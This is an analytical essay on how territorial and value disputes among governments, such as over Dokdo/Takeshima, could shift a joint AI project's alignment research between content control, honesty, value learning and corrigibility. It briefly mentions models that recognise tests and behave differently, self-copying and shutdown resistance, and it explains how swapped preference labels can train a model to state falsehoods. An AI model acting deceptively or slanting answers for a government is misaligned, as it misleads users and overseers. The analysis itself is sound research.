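# How value disputes among states could skew the alignment research agenda of a joint AI project

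## What is in dispute, and the research it touches

Various writers have proposed that several governments jointly fund and oversee a project to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The members would have to agree on what the model should answer, refuse and value, and on some questions their positions are incompatible. For example, South Korea and Japan both claim a group of islets in the sea between them, which Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a sketch of such a project by the research organisation Forethought, names both countries among the founding members.

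The joint model might be asked which country the islets belong to. South Korea's government holds that they are Korean by history, geography and international law, and it pays close attention to wording. KBS World's *Dokdo : Séoul proteste contre la double appellation utilisée par la NHK* reports that the presidential office protested in January 2026 because the Japanese broadcaster NHK had used both names and placed the islets in a Japanese prefecture. A neutral reply could also draw objections. In Dong-Ilbo's *독도는 우리땅” 망설임 없이 답할 ‘한국형 AI’ 만들 때* (2026), an educational newspaper column, the writer objects that chatbots call the islets disputed and wants a Korean AI that calls them Korean without hesitation. The Japanese government would presumably object to that answer.

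Models' answers favour one side on such questions even when nobody has decided that they should. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models from Korean, Chinese, Japanese and American developers about the islets and three other East Asian disputes. On plain factual questions, the answers mostly followed the language of the question. On the disputes, they leaned more towards the country the model came from. Those models are old now, and four of the five were small, but current models have leanings too. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) covers three current models and twenty statements about the Russia–Ukraine war in 112 languages. The answers leaned further towards Russia in the official languages of countries that give Ukraine less aid and less support in United Nations votes. A joint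 project would start from a model with leanings like these, and its members would argue about whether to correct them, and in which direction.

The argument over the islets is about an AI system's alignment target, which is the behaviour, goals or values that its makers want it to have. Developers often write the target down in a document they call a model specification or constitution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. This definition leaves open whose intentions count, a gap that the target fills. According to the paper, researchers in practice work mostly on behaviour, because nobody knows what goals today's systems have, if any.

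A research agenda is the list of research lines that a body funds or requires, with the share of money, staff and compute (computing power) each receives. Members could in principle dispute the target for years without changing the agenda. But a government that insists on a particular target also needs techniques that achieve it, and may come to dislike techniques that hinder it.

### Six lines of research

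Content control is the set of methods developers use to limit what a model may say. In refusal training, they train the model to decline certain kinds of requests, such as how to build a bomb. They can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the material, or add a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's output and blocks prohibited material. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment in which removing biohazard text from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than methods applied after initial training did.

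The same mechanisms apply to topics other than bombs. RBB TODAY's *「北朝鮮が敵」のはずが…韓国軍の独自“国防AI”、「主敵は誰か」の質問に「回答不可」「ERROR」* (2026) reports that when soldiers in South Korea asked the armed forces' own AI services who the country's main enemy was, some were told the question was political and others got an error message. A member of parliament's defence committee demanded an immediate fix so that the answers would match the official view that the enemy is the North Korean regime and its army.

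Steerability is how readily someone can make a model adopt a chosen viewpoint, style or set of rules. A bank that wants its chatbot to be formal and avoid discussing competitors writes this into a system prompt, a hidden text that the model processes before the customer's first message. A diplomat may see steerability as the obvious way out of the islets problem, since one model could give the Korean position in Seoul and the Japanese position in Tokyo. Models' answers already vary by language without anyone planning it. Head Topics' *AI 위안부 질문, 일본어로 물으면 강제동원 인정 비율 56.3%로 하락* reports a test of 27 models by Big Value, a Korean data firm, which asked whether Japan had forcibly mobilised the "comfort women" of its wartime military brothels. The models affirmed this in 94.9% of answers to the Korean question and 56.3% of answers to the Japanese one.

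The diplomat's way out conflicts with the aims of honesty research, which tries to make a model assert only what it believes, disclose what it knows, and be checkable on both. "Believes" here means what the model internally rates as true, which researchers can sometimes estimate by examining its internal workings. If an assistant reports that it has backed up your photographs when the backup failed, it may have made a mistake, such as misreading a log file, but if its own record shows the failure, it was dishonest, and more knowledge would not fix that. A model that states as fact in one city that the islets belong to Korea, and in another that they belong to Japan, asserts at least one thing that it does not rate as true. It could stay honest by attributing each claim to the government that makes it, but this is close to the reply that the Korean columnist complained about. And if a user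 asked whether anyone had instructed the model to answer as it did, an honest model would have to disclose the instruction.

Value learning has a system infer what people want instead of giving it a fixed list of rules, because people are bad at writing down what they want. If someone tells a household robot to keep her desk tidy but puts certain papers back every time it files them away, the robot should conclude that she is still using them. Researchers study a formal version called assistance games, in which the system starts out uncertain about a person's goal and has to learn it while acting. Casper and Mindermann point out that preferences change and may be incomplete to begin with, which remains an unsolved problem. A joint project would add the question of whose preferences the system learns from, since Japanese and Korean citizens would supply different data about the islets. A government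 might also object to the whole method, because a system that learns from citizens can reach an answer that their government rejects.

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its authorised overseers and does not work against them. For example, if you ask a corrigible assistant to book a trip and tell it to stop halfway through, it stops, even though the task is unfinished, and does nothing to make itself harder to interrupt next time. Rivals might be willing to fund corrigibility research together because a system can be corrigible without taking a position on the islets, though they would still have to agree on who counts as an authorised overseer.

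Finally, researchers test models for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. To assess misuse, they run uplift studies, which compare how well people manage a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without the model's help. To assess loss of control, they look for abilities that could contribute to it, such as copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown. The results are getting harder to trust because some models can now recognise a test and behave differently in it. Testing still has broad political support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

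### Two hypotheses

According to the skew hypothesis, value disputes push a joint agenda toward steerability and content control and away from honesty and value learning. The hypothesis builds on the argument in *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) that alignment methods in general are purpose-agnostic, so whoever defines the values decides whether the result protects people or oppresses them. A member state can therefore support refusal training whatever its values and expect to use the results for its own purposes. It can't expect the same of research on honesty or value learning, because either could produce a model that contradicts the government paying for it.

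Under the concentration hypothesis, disputes push the agenda toward problems that all members share, such as corrigibility and catastrophe prevention. Governments that cannot agree on an alignment target can still agree that a model should not help make a pandemic or escape its operators. Casper and Mindermann describe areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by sharing research, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information.

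It is tempting to set these up as rivals, but they are compatible. Take an invented agenda of 100 units, with 30 for content control and steerability, 30 for honesty and value learning, and 40 for corrigibility and catastrophe testing. After some years of quarrelling the figures are 40, 5 and 55. Both hypotheses have come true, and honesty and value learning have paid for both gains. What would separate them is the first figure. The skew hypothesis needs it to rise, while the concentration hypothesis would survive if it fell to 10. (Shares can also mislead. If the whole budget doubles, a line can lose share and still hire people.)

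Part of honesty research, however, may belong with the shared problems because it is value-agnostic, meaning that its results are useful whichever values a member holds. A government that would hate a model that is candid with its citizens still has good reason to want one that is candid with its engineers, since a system that misreports its own actions is dangerous to everyone. Casper and Mindermann list honest, readable chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) among the priorities for preventing loss of control. A joint project might therefore keep research on honesty towards overseers and drop research on honesty towards the public, and a budget with a single line for "honesty" would not show the change.

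### How a dispute could reach the budget

A quarrel about islets moves no money by itself. There are four plausible routes by which it could.

Members fund work they can use at home, because each ministry has to defend its contribution before its own parliament. A model that gives the official answer is easier to defend than a general advance in value learning. The South Korean legislator wanted the armed forces to check their training data and response systems to make sure they gave the right answers, which amounts to a request for content control. Where members can earmark their contributions, many such requests can together shift the research agenda toward content control.

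Members also veto research that threatens them. A veto can only remove work from the agenda, and one determined member may be enough to end a line of research that all the others support. Funding then shifts to work that no member objects to, so vetoes could support the concentration hypothesis as easily as the skew hypothesis. A large contributor that might leave has a veto in practice, even if the rules don't grant one.

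Legal duties create work that someone must be paid to do. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. People have to write, run and update these prompts. A joint project that wanted to release its model in China would presumably have to assign people to this work before any research of its own choosing, even if no one in the project thought the work was worthwhile.

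Researchers also avoid topics that endanger their funding. A scientist who has seen two colleagues lose grants over a politically awkward subject will probably not propose work on it. This effect on the agenda is the hardest to document because unwritten applications, unlike rejected ones, leave no record.

### What would count as evidence

Testing the hypotheses on a real programme requires knowing who paid for it and whether they chose the projects. The first route is much weaker if a scientific board controls pooled money. It also matters who had a veto and whether anyone used it, and which lines of research grew or shrank, ideally based on figures from before and after the dispute. A decline alone proves little, since a line can shrink because the problem got easier or the field lost interest.

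If universities and companies take up the honesty research that a joint project drops, the field's agenda may not be skewed even though the project's is. Outside research would compensate for much less under Forethought's plan, in which members ban frontier training runs outside the project. Honesty research that needs access to the newest models could then be done only within the project.

No joint frontier project exists. Forethought's plan is a proposal, in a note that its author calls work in progress. The closest real project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the governments intend to supply computing time while a non-profit laboratory chooses the projects, and its management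 has yet to set the first programmes. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. Until such a laboratory has been through a few budgets, all the evidence is indirect. National content rules show what a single government asks for when it has no partners to persuade. The European Union's long argument over embryonic stem cells involved a common research budget and a real moral disagreement among the states paying into it, but it concerned biology rather than AI.

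## A proposed treaty organisation and who would set its research agenda

A joint project would need a voting rule to settle disputes such as the one over the islets, and that rule would also determine how much such disputes affect research. Forethought has proposed one in a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation it calls "Intelsat for AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites.

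According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the draft is meant to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the rest to the United States. This should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and quicker to run. The research agenda seems to be among the decisions left to the United States.

### Who holds the votes

The draft has nine founding members. It includes the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand because they already share sensitive information with one another, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea because nobody can make advanced chips without them. Taiwan is also essential to making those chips, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join. China could buy in later as an ordinary member. The founders are all democracies, so the widest disagreements about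 values would probably come with later members.

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Each company would already have alignment researchers and opinions about what they should work on, so the members would be redirecting an existing agenda.

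Voting power depends on equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only governments can vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own with 52% of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15%, so the nine together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. The remaining shareholders have 33%, so they can't block a major decision that all the founders support. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally, each would have 1.875%, and a single dissenter among them would reduce the founders' total to 65.1%. The other founders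 would then need about 1.5 points from the remaining shareholders.

An equal division is unlikely, however. If the eight founders paid in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have well under 1% of the investment. Only countries with more than 1% get a seat on the board of governors, so New Zealand might not have one.

The plan's two versions differ on how major decisions pass. The main text of Forethought's note adds a second condition, which is that two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. The omission matters most if companies buy the full 23% of shares that are for sale. Only 77 of every 100 shares would then carry a vote, and the United States would hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5%. It could pass any major decision alone under the appendix, but would still need five other founders under the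 main text.

| Who buys the 23% | Shares with a vote | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Half governments, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Companies | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies, and the 10% for states in good standing has no vote | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The last row is there because Forethought doesn't settle who, if anyone, votes the 10%. If those shares carry votes, the United States has two-thirds alone only while at least 22 of the companies' 23 points are unsold. If they don't, 12 unsold points are enough. Either way, the United States would start with two-thirds, because nobody can vote unsold shares.

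This assumes that two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that exist. If it means two-thirds of all equity, sales to companies make major decisions harder to pass, because each would need 66.7 of the 77 remaining votes. Forethought expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so this loophole is not a serious flaw in its proposal. But negotiators of a real treaty could easily leave share sales to their finance ministries and find out later that the sales had determined who writes the model specification.

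### What the votes decide

The model specification is a major decision in both versions. The main text refers to alignment targets in general, and the appendix refers to constraints on the AI's constitution, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. The appendix also counts as major the choice of company, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and changes to the treaty. Research priorities are on neither list. Forethought introduces both lists with "include", so a board could add to them, but as the draft stands a simple majority would set the research agenda, which means the United States would set it.

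The eight allies could therefore have some influence over the alignment target but no say in whether the contractor's researchers work on refusal training or honesty. But a government without a vote on research can use its vote on something else to influence that research. South Korea, for example, might refuse to approve a new model until the model gives an acceptable answer about the islets. If the United States needed that vote, the contractor would have to do some content control to get its model released. New models come out often, so South Korea could do this repeatedly.

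A member could also influence research through what it contributes. Under the draft, members can contribute services or products instead of money, so a ministry might offer a team that works on the subject the ministry cares about. Members also share the organisation's profits, and the organisation sells access to its models to non-member countries. A model that customers can adapt to local rules will sell in more places, so members have a commercial reason to fund steerability, whatever their view of the islets.

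Other parts of the draft favour the shared problems. The preamble defines "safe" AI as AI that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that can't help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. This gives corrigibility research and catastrophe testing a basis in the treaty. The organisation must also adopt a responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about the precautions developers take as models become more capable. The policy needs two-thirds of the votes, so allies who have no say over research in general could use the vote to insist on testing.

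The preamble does not mention honesty, but the rule against loyalty to a single country might lead the allies to want honesty research, because they would have to check that the contractor had obeyed the rule. Half of the computing power would be on American territory, and the contractor would probably be American. A German official who wants to know whether the model secretly favours Washington can't learn much by asking it, unless researchers have found ways to tell when a model is hiding something. Members who distrust each other would have a reason to fund this work, though it would support honesty towards overseers more than honesty towards the public.

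### A partnership without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers, data and computing power, but too little of them to keep up with the frontier alone. By the memo's figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Part of the motive is a worry about values, since a country that relies on a foreign model also gets the values its developers built into it.

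Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to make decisions quickly and avoid the long consensus procedures that have slowed earlier international projects. Governments would oversee the partnership, while its appointed leaders would run it with some autonomy. The memo leaves voting rules and similar choices to the founding members. If the leaders were autonomous in practice, a scientific director would set most of the research agenda, and a government that disliked a project would find it hard to stop.

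The memo is vague about alignment research. It proposes that the partnership advance the "trustworthiness and ethical behavior" of AI, partly because companies in high-value industries want reliable models and can't yet buy them. It also proposes funding many small exploratory projects alongside a few large training runs. But it doesn't list lines of alignment research, divide money among them, or specify who decides what counts as ethical when members disagree. "Trustworthiness" can also be interpreted in different ways. A researcher may take it to mean that the model tells the truth about what it has done, while a minister may take it to mean that the model will never embarrass the government.

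However, the plan would let members avoid some of their disputes. They would pool pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and their own companies could then do the post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Most refusal training happens in post-training. If Japan and South Korea were both members, they could share one base model and each train a copy to give its own answer about the islets. The joint budget would then include little refusal training, and someone who looked only at that budget would conclude that the skew hypothesis was wrong, even if every member were working on content control at home.

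Under this arrangement, members would still have to agree on what to leave out of the shared training text, because developers filter data before pre-training. Much of the work on making models honest also takes place in post-training, so it might lose joint funding along with the work on refusals. It would then depend on a member choosing to fund it at home.

### How a funding rule changes the agenda

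Neither plan explains how to divide a research budget, but a small example with invented numbers shows how much the rule matters. Members A, B and C each score six lines of research, giving positive scores to work they want the project to do and negative scores to work they would rather it didn't do. Scores further from zero mean stronger preferences.

| Research line | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
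| Refusal training | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Steerability | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Honesty | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Value learning | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Corrigibility | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Catastrophe testing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the project divides 60 units of money equally among the research lines that its members approve. If it funded all six, each would get 10. Refusal training and steerability would together get 20, as would honesty and value learning, and corrigibility and catastrophe testing.

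If every member has a veto, B strikes out honesty, and B and C both strike out value learning. The four remaining lines get 15 each. The combined share for refusal training and steerability rises from 20 to 30, as does the combined share for corrigibility and catastrophe testing, so both hypotheses hold. If a majority is enough, A and C restore honesty, but value learning stays out because B and C oppose it. Each of the five lines then gets 12.

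The result changes if A's voters regard refusal training as censorship and A scores it at −1 instead of 1. With vetoes, A blocks refusal training, and the three remaining lines get 20 each. Steerability is the only line left in its pair, so the pair gets 20, the same as it would without vetoes. Corrigibility and catastrophe testing together get 40. The concentration hypothesis is now right and the skew hypothesis is wrong, though the rule and the scores from B and C are unchanged.

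The direction of any skew therefore depends on which members object to which research. The skew hypothesis assumes that some governments will object to research on honesty and value learning, while none will object to refusal training. That may be true of some groups of countries, but there is no reason to expect it of every group.

Under Forethought's simple majority rule, a member with more than half the votes decides which research lines survive. If A holds 52% of the votes, all six lines in the original table survive, because A likes them all. If B holds 52%, honesty and value learning are dropped, as they were when every member had a veto. A project like this could have a balanced agenda for years and lose it after one election in the largest member, even with no new dispute among the others.

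Counting votes also ignores how much the members care. Value learning is worth 3 to A and −1 each to B and C. If A offered B and C each something worth slightly more than 1, such as extra computing time, all three would be better off and the project would keep the research. Bargaining would also save refusal training in the version where A objects to it, since it is worth 4 to B, who could easily compensate A. The project will probably keep more lines of research if members can make deals than if they can only vote.

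### Letting willing members pay

The organisation could instead have two budgets. All members would pay for the research they all accept, and those who want more would pay for optional programmes. The European Space Agency works roughly like this, with a science programme that every member funds and other programmes that members choose to join. Abecassis and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that countries could contribute different amounts of money, computing power, data or staff and receive access in proportion.

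In the example, all three members would pay for refusal training, steerability, corrigibility and catastrophe testing. A and C could add an honesty programme, and A could be the sole funder of value learning. B would not contribute to either.

B would accept this if it objected only to paying. But it may be worried about the results, because a technique that makes models more candid could end up in the model its own citizens use. It would then object no matter who paid, and might demand that the honesty team lose access to the joint model. Forethought's draft would make this harder to resolve, because the organisation owns everything its research produces, so an optional programme would belong to B as well. The European Union faced both kinds of objection over embryonic stem cells, and compromised by keeping a common budget but restricting what it could fund.

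Optional programmes also favour the states with the most money to spend. Suppose the common budget is still 60 units, with 15 for each of the four lines. A and C add 10 for honesty, A adds 5 for value learning, and B, which is rich, adds 40 for refusal training. Refusal training and steerability now have 70 of the 115 units, or 61%, up from half with vetoes and no optional programmes. Honesty and value learning, which had nothing before, have 13%. The skew hypothesis holds here without anyone blocking anything, because B was willing to spend more.

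### Official talks between the United States and China

The United States and China disagree about what an AI should say far more than the nine founders in Forethought's proposal do, so any research the two countries agreed to do together would be good evidence of what research can go ahead despite such a disagreement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, but they do not appear to have announced any joint research since.

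The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes an exchange on AI during economic and trade talks. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the exchange, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A few days later, after a summit in Washington, each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the governments will have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They went ahead without using the same name for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers, and the Chinese government calls AI.

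The planned US-China incident channel will need officials more than researchers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. The experts VOA consulted did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation.

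Testing is the closest the talks have come to research. In a 10 November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the same aim.) Sharing existing knowledge about testing is useful, but it doesn't require either government to fund anything new.

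Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement.

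The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and neither seems to have published its results. On 24 November, the commentator Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system, which is a matter of regulation. Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments by agreeing on research priorities.

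The talks cover accidents, testing and human control, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. But this is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the dialogue has no research budget to concentrate. It is also unclear whether value disputes are what prevents joint research. On 16 November the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent defended such restrictions in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Protecting a lead would give two governments a reason to keep their research to themselves even if they agreed completely about what an AI should say.

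## The argument that alignment methods are a censor's toolkit

The skew hypothesis assumes that governments with opposed values can use the same techniques to get the models they each want. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that they can. The paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

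Ball and Hackemann worry about people deliberately misusing alignment methods, which is a separate problem from an AI that pursues goals nobody gave it. Because the methods can serve any purpose, training that makes a model withhold bomb-making instructions can also make it leave a massacre out of its account of history.

The paper describes the threats of censorship, which makes information unavailable to users, and manipulation, which gives them a distorted version of it. Users may never suspect that an answer is slanted, whereas after a refusal they at least know that something is missing and can look elsewhere.

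Every alignment method suppresses or changes some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They accept that some cases remain unclear, because societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech differently.

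The islets case could fall on either side of the test, depending on how the model answers. A model that refuses to explain Japan's claim keeps information from users, while one that calls the islets Korean but explains Japan's claim when asked does not. Members of a joint project would probably argue more about the model that explains the claim, and the test cannot clearly settle that case.

### Where a censor can intervene

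Ball and Hackemann compare censorship in pre-training, in post-training and at inference time, when the model is deployed with system prompts and classifiers. For each stage, they examine what a censor would need and how deep the change would go.

| | Pre-training filtering | Post-training alignment | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Running service |
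| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings are judgements based on how each method works. A model can't supply a fact that developers removed from its pre-training text unless later training or the user provides it. Post-training changes the weights, so its effects last, though further training can undo them. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, and whoever runs the service can rewrite it immediately.

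Quick changes to a model can also go wrong. Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its behaviour then shifted, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. Ball and Hackemann report that an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led to antisemitic answers and praise for Hitler.

The table suggests that a ministry may need very little from a joint research agenda. If it runs the model at home, it can write a system prompt in an afternoon that makes the model give the official answer on the islets. But users can often defeat such controls with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's restrictions. The ministry would therefore want researchers to develop controls that withstand jailbreaks, and so would an official whose job is to prevent biological attacks.

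### Preference training, step by step

Much of post-training consists of showing a model which answers people prefer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version of RLHF.

Developers start with a model already partly trained to answer questions. For each prompt $x$, the model writes two answers, and a human labeller chooses the better one. Labellers can also rank more answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked four to nine, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

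The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption is that the probability of a labeller preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The developers adjust the reward model to minimise the average of the following loss over all the comparisons:

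$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

As in the first formula, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ converts the gap between their scores into a probability. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower.

Finally, the developers train the original model to write answers that score well:

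$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the two models' answers have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the drift counts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used such a penalty. Without it, the model may drift into kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably, or settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it. The best solution makes the probability of each answer proportional to

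$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a user asks which country the islets belong to, and the model can only answer "Korea" or "Japan". At first, it gives each answer half the time. The labellers choose "Korea", and the reward model learns to score it 2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model answers "Korea" 88% of the time.

If the developers swap the chosen and rejected answers in the data, without changing any code, the reward model learns the opposite gap and the trained model answers "Japan" 88% of the time. None of the formulas has a term for whether an answer is true or fair, so any such standard has to come from the labels.

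The result also depends on the starting model. If it already answers "Korea" 70% of the time, labels that favour Korea raise this to 95%, while the swapped labels raise "Japan" only to 76%. Raising "Japan" to 95% would take a gap of about 3.7 points instead of 2, or a smaller $\beta$. The starting model's leaning also comes from data, mainly the pre-training text. A government whose view is rare in the world's writing can still use the method, but it needs a larger gap or a smaller $\beta$.

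Rafailov and colleagues' own method skips the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The swap also works with this method. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit* (arxiviq, 2026), a newsletter article about Ball and Hackemann's paper, describes a censor who labels state-approved accounts as chosen and neutral historical facts as rejected.

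Swapped labels can also make a model dishonest. Rafailov and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to state it as true in half its answers. Preference training lets them select the behaviour they want from everything the model has learned. With the labels reversed, the same training would teach the model to state the misconception as true, even though it has learned that the misconception is false.

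The people who write the labelling instructions and choose the labellers therefore have a lot of power. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six model families from five companies. He argues that the choice of objectives and data determines the result far more than the details of the algorithm do. The documents gave little information about how the companies selected and trained labellers, and often left unclear who had authority over the objectives.

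### Changing the constitution

A government that wanted to use RLHF to give a model different values would have to collect new human labels, which takes time and money. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) avoids much of this work by replacing human labels about harmful answers with 16 written principles.

The researchers first gave a model prompts designed to produce harmful answers. They had it criticise and revise each answer according to a randomly drawn principle, then trained a new model on the revisions. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose between them according to one of the principles. One principle asked which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels about helpfulness, and the remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

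The labelling model used the 16 principles to label 182,831 comparisons. If a ministry replaced all 16 with an instruction to choose the answer that agrees with the government's published position, the model could relabel every comparison without any new human judgements. Bai and colleagues list the speed of relabelling as an advantage of the method. They say they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a wider group revise them and adapt them to the place where the model will operate. That advice is reasonable, but a government could also quote it to justify training the model to give the government's own answer about the islets.

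One advantage of a constitution is that members who distrust each other can read it. A Japanese diplomat can read 16 sentences and object to one of them, whereas nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels by reading them. Being able to read it helps only if the developers used the published version and nobody adds a system prompt that overrides it.

Bai and colleagues also wanted their model to explain its objections instead of giving evasive replies, and report that it was almost never evasive. A constitution can therefore make a model more open about what it won't do, if its principles require that openness.

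### Three kinds of pluralism

Some researchers want to stop alignment from imposing a single set of values on everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could reflect different values.

An Overton pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Asked about the islets, it would set out both countries' claims. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The Japanese answer might meet the second condition in Tokyo but not in Seoul, so somebody has to choose which population to use.

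A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. Its answers have to be consistent with that perspective or follow from it.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of the population held one view, the model would express it in 60% of its answers. This is useful for simulating an opinion survey but poorly suited to answering one person's question about a border.

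Preference training tends to work against this last kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers on an international opinion survey before and after alignment training. The distance between Gemma's answers and those of people in Japan rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 means identical. It rose for every model compared with the Japanese answers, though for GPT-3 only from 0.42 to 0.43. These models are old and many were small, so current ones may behave differently.

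But RLHF can also broaden the range of views in a model's answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to train a single small model to present several viewpoints. This supports the claim that the method isn't tied to any one purpose, since developers can reward variety as easily as conformity.

Minority users gain most from steerable pluralism. A model trained on the average preference may be of little use to people far from that average, and steering lets them ask for advice that fits their own religion or culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists cultural alignment and personalisation as common uses. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the approach as emphasising user sovereignty, with the model as a "steerable container" for values.

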